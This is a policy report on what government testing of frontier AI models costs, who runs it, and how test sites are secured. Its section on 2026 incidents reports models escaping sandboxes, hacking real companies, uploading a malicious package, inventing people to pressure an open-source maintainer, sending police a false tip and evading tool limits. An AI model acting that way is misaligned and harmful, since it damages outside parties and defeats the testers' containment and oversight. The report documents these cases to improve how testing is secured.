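The numbers of tasks and attempts are realistic. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed results from 228 tasks that METR used. METR ran each model around eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

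The price is harder to estimate. In September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40. An agent rereads its earlier work at every step, so most of its tokens are charged at the lower reading price, and many developers discount repeated text further. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put the cost of using OpenAI's model as an engineer at under $6 an hour. At the example's price of $5 per million tokens, each attempt costs $25, which would pay for just over four hours at $6 an hour. The example's price is therefore plausible for a leading model, but a government should get a quote before it sets its budget.

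Giving the model ten times as many tokens raises the bill to $500,000 and can greatly change the result. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the length of hacking task, in skilled human time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this length from about 2 hours to 14 hours for the leading models. Models solved about 8% of the institute's narrower hacking tasks only when given 10 million tokens or more.

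Newer models also gained more from a larger token limit than older ones. The institute estimated that progress over the past year was about 60% faster when it allowed 50 million tokens than when it allowed 2.5 million. A government that keeps the same limit from year to year may therefore underestimate how fast the danger is growing.

More tokens don't improve scores on every test. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual token limit. The gains were largest where a model could check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it crashed. A tester can save money by raising the limit in stages until the score stops improving.

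A government with its own chips would run the tests on them instead. At the rate used for fine-tuning, 10 billion tokens would take about 1,400 chip-hours. But chips work much less efficiently when a model writes one token at a time. If they run at a tenth of that rate, the tests would take about 14,000 chip-hours, or $35,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour. Four servers could finish in 18 days. With ten times the tokens, the government would need about 207 chips to finish in four weeks.

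### What evaluations have cost in practice

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the best public records of evaluation costs. It covers nine models run on nine sets of tests in programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts used about 2.5 billion tokens and cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each.

Those attempts averaged about 115,000 tokens, so a 5-million-token attempt is more than 40 times as long. The average price was about $16 per million tokens, at which the 200-task example would cost $160,000 instead of $50,000. Prices for a given level of ability have fallen since then, but a government usually wants to test the newest and most expensive model.

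| Tokens per attempt | Total for 200 tasks, ten attempts each | Cost at $5 per million | Cost at $16 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5 million** | 10 billion | $50,000 | $160,000 |
| **50 million** | 100 billion | $500,000 | $1.6 million |

Later cost figures vary widely. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) found that a single programming task cost between $0.08 and $32, depending on the model and its harness. Running one agent through all 165 tasks in GAIA, a test of general assistance, cost as much as $2,829. Spending more did not guarantee a better result. Hugging Face cites two agents on the same web-browsing test, one scoring 40% for $1,577 and the other 42% for $171.

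Some tests require chips even when the developer runs the model. In RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills, a model works on seven engineering problems and can use between one and six H100 chips for eight hours on each. One pass through the test takes 56 to 336 chip-hours, not counting the computing needed to run the model itself. A complete run of PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500.

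Repeating tests multiplies all these costs. Hugging Face estimates that eight attempts at every task would have raised the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's bill from $40,000 to about $320,000. But a single attempt can be very misleading. On one customer-service test, an agent succeeded in 60% of single attempts, but its success rate fell to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. The lower number should matter to someone buying an assistant, while a government worried about hacking should care more about whether the model ever succeeds, because an attacker can keep trying.

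Ndzomga proposes saving money by keeping only the tasks that earlier agents solved 30–70% of the time. This cut the number of tasks by 44–70%, and the remaining tasks still ranked agents reliably, putting about nine in ten pairs in the right order even in the hardest comparison. They were much worse at predicting an agent's actual score.

That is a serious drawback for a government with a fixed danger threshold, which needs to know the score itself. The method also discards the tasks that almost no earlier model could solve, where a new dangerous ability would first appear. It is better suited to routine, low-compute comparisons in the time between full examinations.

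### How longer tasks raise the bill

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Suppose a new model can complete about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours. It will probably pass nearly all one-hour tasks, so a government that tests it only on those won't find the limits of its abilities.

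UK AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a task takes a person. In one simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. At the same rate, a 27-hour task would need about 40 million. Attempting 200 such tasks ten times each would cost $400,000 at $5 per million tokens. This is a minimum, because failed attempts often use up the whole token budget and harder tasks may need much more. On MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs, one recent model used up to a billion tokens.

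The cost of measuring human performance rises too. METR times tasks by hiring professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. At $150 an hour, a rate METR has used to price human work, one person's 27-hour attempt costs about $4,000. Three attempts at each of 200 tasks would cost $2.4 million, six times the price of the tokens.

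No government needs to pay for all of that. An expert can estimate how long a task would take, although the estimate is less reliable than a timed attempt. The government can also use fewer long tasks and spend less on short ones. Twenty well-chosen long tasks may be more useful than 200 short ones. Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI models, so dozens of tasks in that range probably add little to a test.

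A single task can be expensive if it has no natural end. The Decoder reported that METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, with a budget of up to $10,000 each. One attempt per model could cost $60,000, more than the entire Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost.

A government should not expect its total bill to fall as models become cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) observes that the cost of reaching a given level of ability drops quickly. But each new model can also do longer tasks, which use more tokens. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes both trends and suggests that thorough and timely evaluation might cost millions of dollars a year.

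### Trials with human participants

To measure uplift, testers randomly assign people to different groups, give each group different tools and compare their work.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial of this kind. Each participant actively worked for eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight.

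A trial with more participants costs more but can detect smaller effects. Suppose 20% of people can complete a biology task without a model, and the government wants to know whether a new model raises this to 40%. By the usual statistical standards, it needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each of the 160 participants works for 80 hours at $50 an hour, their pay comes to $640,000, not including the cost of laboratory space, materials and supervision. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% would take more than three times as many people.

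Recruitment and training also take too long for most pre-release examinations. A government can instead run trials on models already available and use cheaper automated tests to judge whether a new model is clearly stronger than those. A higher test score may not mean that people get more help from the model, but this approach is probably the best a government can do in 30 days.

### The people who run an examination

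CAISSI divides its work among six teams, which cover cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the security of AI agents, the use of AI in real settings, the assessment of frontier models, and partnerships. A major examination needs people with several different skills:

- **Infrastructure engineers** connect the tests to the model, run thousands of attempts in parallel and find the ones that failed for technical reasons.
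- **Elicitation engineers** improve the model's instructions and harness until it performs as well as they can make it.
- **Subject specialists** write the tasks and judge whether an answer would help a real attacker.
- **Statisticians** decide how many attempts are necessary and how much confidence the results deserve.
- **A project lead** negotiates with the developer, keeps the work on schedule and writes the report.

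The engineering is harder than it may sound. Before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software, setting up a single existing set of tests could take a person a week. They found harnesses that failed without an error message, which made models look worse than they were. Some providers replaced the weights behind a service without telling customers, so a tester could unknowingly examine two different models in the same week. Using AI to help read the records, the team found agents that had looked up the answers online.

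Suppose ten people work on an examination for four weeks. At $350,000 a year each, including overheads, they cost about $270,000, more than five times the $50,000 token bill in the earlier example. If the government raises the limit to 50 million tokens, the tokens cost more than the team.

The team also needs test tasks before the model arrives. If a specialist takes three days to write and check each task, 200 tasks take 600 working days, or nearly three years for one person. The government can reuse these tasks, but only until models can do nearly all of them or have learned the answers during training.

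AI can take over some of this work, such as reading records and writing software, but it is less useful for deciding what to test. In METR's November 2026 study, researchers asked models to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A government will therefore probably still need experienced test designers for now.

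### Two budgets for the American centre

Two US policy organisations have estimated how much money the centre now called CAISSI would need. In 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP) priced a "limited" centre at $26 million a year and an "equipped" one at $84 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an expanded centre, "CAISI+", which would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run.

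| Item | IFP's "equipped" centre | The Federation's "CAISI+" |
|---|---|---|
| **Setting up** | No separate sum | $155–275 million |
| **Running costs per year** | Up to $84 million | $67–155 million |
| **Main staff** | About 150 people, if the four main areas of work consist entirely of staff costs | 80–150 technical staff |
| **Support staff** | One for every six to ten technical staff | 15–20% of all staff |
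| **Computing** | 8% of staff and overhead costs, or about $5.7 million a year | A secure cluster, perhaps of 128–512 chips, plus capacity at national laboratories |
| **Main additional role** | Standards and coordination with industry | Emergency warnings to the president and long-term safety research |

IFP's $84 million includes $24.6 million to develop tests and standards, $13.7 million to run tests and follow developments in AI, $10.2 million to share findings and work with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million to bring experts into government. Most of the rest pays for leadership, support staff, overheads, outside contractors and computing.

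The two plans have different totals, but both would give the centre roughly the same number of technical staff, and the Federation's range for running costs includes IFP's figure. The main difference is that the Federation would build a secure facility where the centre could hold developers' weights. The chips would be only a small part of that expense, since renting 512 for a year at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $11 million.

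IFP's computing budget looks too small if the centre pays for its own tokens. With $5.7 million, the centre could run about 114 tests of 10 billion tokens each, but only 11 of 100 billion. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and UK AISI has found that the latest models still improve when given over 100 million tokens per attempt. The budget would be more reasonable if developers paid to run the model, as they might under a testing agreement.

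IFP also expects its tests to last many years before they need major updates, so engineers could move on to other work after building them. This seems optimistic, because METR has already had to add much longer tasks to keep up with the models. The centre would probably need to keep most of its test designers permanently.

The high-security facility in the Federation's plan could take years to build, and much of its benefit depends on developers agreeing to hand over their weights. If developers instead offer fine-tuning and access to their models' internal activity on their own servers, the government could end up with an expensive building it seldom uses. Hiring the staff first and using existing laboratories in the meantime, as the Federation also suggests, would reduce that risk.

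Congress is closer to paying for IFP's limited centre than for either of the larger ones. The administration requested $27 million for the 2027 fiscal year, up from about $15 million available in 2026. Transformer reported that House rules had capped the centre's funding in the June bill at $20 million, although an earlier draft of a broader AI bill would have authorised $100 million.

### Whether access, staff or chips run out first

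Access time is usually the tightest limit on examining a private developer's unreleased model. If the developer allows five days, a team with a month of tests can do little to fit them in, even with plenty of money. Extra chips help only slightly, because people still have to read the results, correct mistakes and repeat tests.

Once the US centre has a model, its most serious shortage is staff. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) put the centre at 20–30 full-time employees in March 2026. A ten-person examination would occupy at least a third of them, so two major releases in the same month could leave almost nobody to write new tests or answer questions from other agencies. At the end of September 2026, the centre's careers page listed no openings on any of its six teams.

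A larger budget would help, but federal pay rules limit the salaries it can fund. According to Mahmood, the ordinary federal pay scale stops at $195,200 a year, and bonuses can raise the total to $250,600, while the median software engineer at a leading AI company earns more than $500,000. Experts who join the government may also have to sell their shares in technology companies. CAISSI requires its employees to be US citizens and to work in person in Washington or San Francisco. Some people will accept lower pay to serve the public or to get early access to the most advanced models, but a government can't count on finding dozens of them within a few months.

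A comparison with Britain gives some support to the view that staff matter most. Transformer reported that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by UK AISI, which has a much larger staff, and none found by the American centre. However, the developers chose what to include, and the American testers may have found problems that nobody published.

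For ordinary tests, a shortage of chips is the easiest to fix, because a government can rent them or use the developer's. Classified tests are an exception. In 2025, US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, acquired 28 H100 chips for classified work. Mahmood reports that its chief data officer knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with that much computing power on classified networks. At the rate assumed earlier, the 28 chips together would take about three weeks to process the 10 billion tokens in the smaller test budget and almost seven months to process the 100 billion in the larger one.

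## Setting up a secure place to run the tests

A test site has to protect the developer's weights and the government's test questions from theft, and stop the model from reaching computers outside the test. Governments have long experience of guarding secrets, but containing a model is a newer problem, and several testers, including UK AISI, failed at it in 2026.

### Four places to run a model

Testers can send questions to the developer's servers, work at the developer's offices, move the model's weights to a government building, or use shared hardware that hides each side's secrets from the other.

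| Arrangement | Who can see the questions and answers | Who holds the weights | What a leak would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer's interface** | The testers and the developer | The developer | The developer could train its next model on the questions. A thief with the testers' access key could use a version with reduced safeguards. |
| **Developer's premises** | The testers and, usually, the developer | The developer, though testers may inspect them under supervision | The questions could leak as above, and testers could carry away trade secrets. |
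| **Government facility** | The government | The developer and the government | A thief could run and alter the model indefinitely, and the developer would lose its most valuable asset. |
| **Shared secure hardware** | The government sees its own questions, and both sides see only the results they agreed to release | The developer | A flaw in the hardware could expose both sides' secrets at once. |

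The developer's interface is the cheapest and quickest option, and it is good enough for most unclassified tests. But the developer's servers must process the questions in readable form, so the government has to trust any promise not to log them.

Working at the developer's offices makes sense when testers need documents or activations that the company won't send outside. It does little to protect the test questions, because the tests still run on the company's machines. For classified questions, the company would also need an approved room and staff with security clearances.

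If the weights move to a government facility, the government can question the model in private, but the developer has to trust the government's security. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 1,000 GB, which fits on a portable drive smaller than a phone, so one dishonest employee could steal it. The Federation of American Scientists therefore recommends "air-gapped" machines, which have no connection to any outside network, for the most sensitive work. Less sensitive tests could run at the Energy Department's laboratories. The Federation warns that unless the American centre has a sufficiently secure site, hosting weights there would carry an unacceptable risk of theft.

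### RAND's five security levels

In May 2024, the US research organisation RAND published a report on protecting model weights from theft. The report defined five security levels, each according to the strongest attacker that a site at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
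| **2** | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| **3** | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| **4** | A routine operation by a leading state hacking agency | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| **5** | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

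RAND's advice included keeping few copies of the weights, giving few people access to them and limiting how fast data can leave the site. A limit of 100 kilobytes per second would allow about 25,000 tokens of text a second, but a thief would need almost four months to copy a 1,000 GB model at that rate.

In 2024, RAND did not think any developer could yet reach Level 5. The Federation wants a government test site to meet that standard. It cites researchers at Gladstone AI, a consulting firm, who judged that neither existing data centres nor AI companies were secure enough to stop theft by a hostile state.

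Developers have since tightened their security. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in April. Anthropic cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to model weights, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These steps fit RAND's advice, but they can't prove which attackers the company could stop.

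A government doesn't need Level 5 security for every test. An open-weight model needs no protection from theft, although the test questions may need it. For a private model, the government's site should be at least as secure as the developer's own, because a thief will target whichever copy is easiest to steal.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is an area of a computer that the chip seals off from everything else on the machine, so that even the machine's owner can't look inside. A government could use one to put private questions to a private model:

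1. The two sides agree on a program that will load the model, ask the questions, mark the answers and release only certain results. Both inspect the code and calculate its fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the code.
2. The operator starts the program inside the enclave. The chip encrypts whatever the program stores in memory.
3. The chip issues a signed statement containing the fingerprint of the program it is running. Each side checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches its own.
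4. The developer encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can unlock them, and sends them in. The government does the same with its questions.
5. The model answers the questions inside the enclave, and the program marks the answers.
6. The agreed results leave the enclave, and the program erases everything else.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has piloted this kind of evaluation with UK AISI and Anthropic. The pilot used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, so it tested the procedure but not whether it works at scale. A frontier model would need enclaves on many chips to work together.

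Both sides also have to trust the hardware. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that lets someone with physical access to a server extract its secret keys using equipment that costs less than $1,000. Whoever houses the machine could therefore cheat, so it should probably be kept in a building that neither side controls alone.

The bigger drawback for testers is that they may not be able to read the model's full answers. METR more than halved its estimate of GPT-5.4's abilities only after people read the records of its attempts. The two sides could agree to release full records, but the developer would find it harder to be sure that none of the data revealed the weights as more of it left the enclave. An enclave is therefore better suited to a fixed list of classified questions with clear answers than to a hacking exercise that lasts for hours.

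### Building the testbed

A model that can run commands needs a safe, isolated place to run them, which engineers call a sandbox. Testers usually use a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical computer with others but can't normally reach their files. The model itself runs elsewhere, and the harness passes its commands to the virtual machine and sends back the results.

For hacking tests, testers connect several virtual machines into a simulated company network called a cyber range. It might have a staff laptop, a mail server and a database containing the "flag", the text the model has to steal.

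A government doesn't have to write all this software itself. In 2024, UK AISI released Inspect, a free toolkit for evaluations. The tester supplies a set of tasks, a method for attempting them and a rule for scoring the results. Inspect then runs the attempts, passes the model's commands to sandboxes and saves a log of every message and command. Another institute can repeat the test with the same files. UK AISI has since released Transect, an open-source tool that helps people follow an agent's work through a long log and check their interpretation against it.

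A sandbox can also leak information about the testers. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had worked out the institute's name and an operator's identity from inside a sandbox, despite initial countermeasures. It also pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Such details are strong clues to a model that it is being tested, and a similar leak at a classified site could reveal much more.

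### How tests reached the real internet in 2026

OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models that hacked Hugging Face had first escaped a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which models had broken into real organisations from test environments run by Irregular. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

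- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. It carried on after recognising that the company was real.
- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, and the model used stolen credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's network. It had reasoned that the upload would be unacceptable on the real internet, but convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines' clocks showed the year 2026.
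- An experimental model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped of its own accord when it realised that the company was real.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in records its first search had missed. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious.

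UK AISI had a different problem, because it had deliberately given its agents internet access to download tools. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the 19 out-of-scope actions came from 10 of 122 runs, nine of them with Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

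The institute's security team noticed the problem on July 28, when data left a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within about an hour, but the activity had begun on July 25, and the institute had no system for monitoring the runs live. Faulty instructions also led some agents to believe they had to go beyond the task's limits to solve it, although this does not explain every case.

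Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes less serious events. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to U.S. federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact.

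In the best-known case, on July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026). *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

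### What the testers changed

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident. On October 1, it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests, and could resume most of the paused tests. Internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This makes the tests safer but somewhat less realistic, since real attackers can go online. One compromise is to stock the sandbox with copies of the tools an attacker would download.

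OpenAI moved its training and testing to offline environments and told its strongest models to attack them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. A government should not assume that a sandbox is secure just because it has contained older models.

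Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules for everyone who tests those models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model, and testers must keep the access keys outside the sandbox. Before a test, they should let the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision and confirm that the task is solvable in principle. A government with a weak facility may therefore lose access to the model.

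The Anthropic rules also cover the wording of prompts. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", because a model given the second prompt may conclude that the internet is fake if it finds a connection. But a prompt is only an extra precaution. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), from Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. UK AISI (2026) also says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

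### A checklist for judging a facility

- **Theft:** The operators can name the strongest attacker on RAND's scale that they expect to stop, and outside specialists have tried to break in.
- **Copies:** No one can copy or move the weights alone, and the agreement with the developer sets a date for deleting them.
- **Secrecy:** Both sides have a written list of who can read the questions, the answers and the logs.
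- **Isolation:** The sandbox has no internet access by default, and staff check this before every evaluation.
- **Access keys:** The keys stay outside the sandbox, expire quickly, and staff can cancel them at once.
- **Escape attempts:** The model under test has tried to break out of the sandbox, ideally inside a second sandbox with no internet access.
- **Tasks:** Someone has solved each task by the intended route, and the prompt states which systems the model may attack.
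- **Live monitoring:** A separate program watches the model's reasoning, commands and network traffic. It can stop a run and alert a person.
- **Emergency shutdown:** Staff have rehearsed cutting off the machines, and know how to contact the developer and any outsiders affected.
- **Records:** The operators keep complete logs for at least a year, since some incidents come to light months later.

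## National laboratories and classified computing in the United States

The Energy Department's laboratories already have guarded sites where scientists have worked on nuclear secrets since the 1940s. CAISI would need years to build anything similar. But the laboratories exist mainly for science and weapons work, and some of them now rely on the models the government might want them to evaluate.

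### What the laboratories can do that CAISSI can't

To judge whether a model's answer about nuclear weapon design is dangerous, a tester must know which details are correct. Those details are secret, and a civilian engineer without a clearance could not legally read them. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia employ cleared scientists who already know them, and the laboratories' classified networks let these scientists put secret questions to a model without the developer seeing them.

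The national laboratories also have wet labs, where people work with chemicals and living cells. Testers can use these to find out whether a novice with a chatbot can carry out a procedure, which is harder than describing it. OpenAI says the national laboratories have about 15,000 scientists, far more than CAISI employs.

The Department of Energy already does some testing of its own. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists adversarial tests of models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and for cyberattacks on the power grid. It also mentions testbeds for new AI tools and assessments of models' scientific abilities.

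This work could grow. In mid-2025, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested the department as one place that could run evaluations of those weapons risks, according to Horizon. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would put the department in charge of testing. The laboratories can already take on work for other agencies, so CAISSI could pay one to run a test even without a new law.

### The machines

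| Machine | Laboratory | Main chips | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **El Capitan** | Lawrence Livermore | About 45,000 from AMD | Running; second-fastest in the world |
| **Frontier** | Oak Ridge | About 38,000 from AMD | Running; third |
| **Aurora** | Argonne | About 64,000 from Intel | Running; fourth |
| **Lux** | Oak Ridge | AMD's MI355X | Opened in November 2026; 14th |
| **Venado** | Los Alamos | 2,560 from Nvidia | On a classified network since 2025 |
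| **Equinox** | Argonne | 10,000 from Nvidia | Announced for delivery in 2026 |
| **Solstice** | Argonne | 100,000 from Nvidia | Planned |

The top three rankings come from Xinhua's *全球超算500强新榜单发布 中国超算蝉联榜首* (2026), a report on the November TOP500 list. A Chinese machine leads that list. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists El Capitan with 11.34 million cores, the small processing units inside chips. At 252 cores per chip, El Capitan has about 45,000 chips.

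*AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) reports that Lux is the first of two machines AMD is developing under a $1 billion deal with the Department of Energy. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes the plans for Equinox and Solstice.

The list ranks machines by their speed at arithmetic on eight-byte numbers, which scientific simulations need. Language models use much shorter, less precise numbers, so a high rank doesn't make a machine good at running them. Newer chips are much faster at arithmetic on these shorter numbers, and Equinox should therefore run a language model faster than Frontier with about a quarter as many chips. A developer that runs its model on Nvidia chips may also have to adapt its software to work on AMD's or Intel's.

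### OpenAI's weights on Venado

In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI presented the deal as part of an effort to work with the Trump administration. By August, o3 was running on Venado, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). The laboratory had moved Venado to a classified network earlier that year, and researchers at all three weapons laboratories share the machine.

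The deal shows that a leading developer will put private weights on a government computer if it trusts the site. However, OpenAI supplied o3 for research, and the laboratory planned to use Venado to study subjects including the ageing of plutonium and safeguards against biological threats. The laboratory's announcement doesn't mention any right to inspect or retrain the weights, which testers would need in order to look for hidden abilities. The model also arrived about four months after its public release. A pre-release examination would be much harder to arrange, because OpenAI would have to deliver an unfinished model to a classified site within days.

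### A classifier for nuclear questions

In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear arsenal. NNSA experts red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment, meaning that they tried to make it misbehave as a malicious user might. Anthropic believed that no frontier model had run in such an environment before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

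After a year of these tests, the two sides built a classifier that flags conversations about making nuclear weapons. Anthropic describes the method:

1. NNSA wrote a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of classification that it could share with the company.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
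3. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate test conversations. This way, the company did not have to reveal its users' chats and NNSA did not have to reveal its secrets.
4. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic improved it and repeated the cycle.

The test set contained more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons questions, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

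These figures are only weak evidence that the classifier rarely flags harmless conversations. All the errors were missed weapons questions, so the 5.2% miss rate and 3.8% overall error rate imply that about 73% of the 300 prompts concerned weapons, leaving about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would still have a 45% chance of flagging none of those 80.

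Even a 1% false-positive rate would matter, because nearly all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, the classifier would raise about ten false alarms for every dangerous conversation it caught.

Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled them harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

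The project shows how an agency can turn secret knowledge into a safeguard that a company can use. But the list had to omit any warning sign too secret to share. Anthropic's account also omits what the NNSA experts learned about Claude's nuclear knowledge, so the public knows how well the filter performed in a small test, but not how dangerous the model would be without it.

### The Los Alamos biology study

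In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a study of AI help in a biology laboratory. OpenAI (2024) planned to test both experts and novices, who would talk to GPT-4o and show it their equipment through a camera. In early trials, volunteers found the voice and video distracting, and the model often gave instructions to press red buttons that did not exist. The researchers switched to a text model, ChatGPT o1, and limited the final trial to novices.

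*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes that trial. Ten Los Alamos employees with no experience of laboratory biology tried to make *E. coli* bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The task is harmless but uses techniques that a malicious person might also need. Five participants had ChatGPT and the internet, and five had only the internet. Each had two attempts at the procedure, which took about three days.

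On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished all the steps, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. After the second attempts, a chemical test confirmed proinsulin from three people in the ChatGPT group and two in the other group. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the groups harder to compare.

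Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and say only that its results are consistent with uplift. Los Alamos National Laboratory's publicity article, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), makes the stronger claim that the findings show ways AI can raise novices' skills.

The study is probably most useful to a government as evidence about the method. The paper came out 17 months after the announcement, by which time OpenAI had replaced o1 with newer models. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such trials are too slow to repeat for every release. They suggest running a few large trials to find exactly where AI helps people, then turning those points into automated tests for later models. This work would suit a national laboratory, since it requires a wet laboratory and patience more than early access to models.

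Larger trials are possible. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of its kind, in which novices attempted five laboratory tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they learned who had used AI, which guards against choosing a favourable analysis afterwards.

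### The TRAINS taskforce

CAISSI has a formal way to ask the laboratories for help. In November 2024, its predecessor set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it also chairs. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members were:

- the Defense Department, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA
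- the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health

By May 2026, participants came from more than 10 agencies. They develop evaluation methods together, assess national security risks and red-team jointly. Their work includes nuclear, chemical and biological threats, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

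Each member is supposed to contribute expertise and technical infrastructure, but the announcement doesn't commit anyone to a number of staff or chip-hours. CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department and can't order an Energy Department laboratory to free up a machine. When a model arrives 30 days before its release, CAISSI therefore depends on a laboratory having staff and computer time to spare.

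### Computing for science and for tests

An examination would need only a small part of these machines. At the rates assumed earlier, the larger test budget of 100 billion tokens would occupy 207 chips, about 8% of Venado, for four weeks. The whole machine could finish the work in less than two and a half days.

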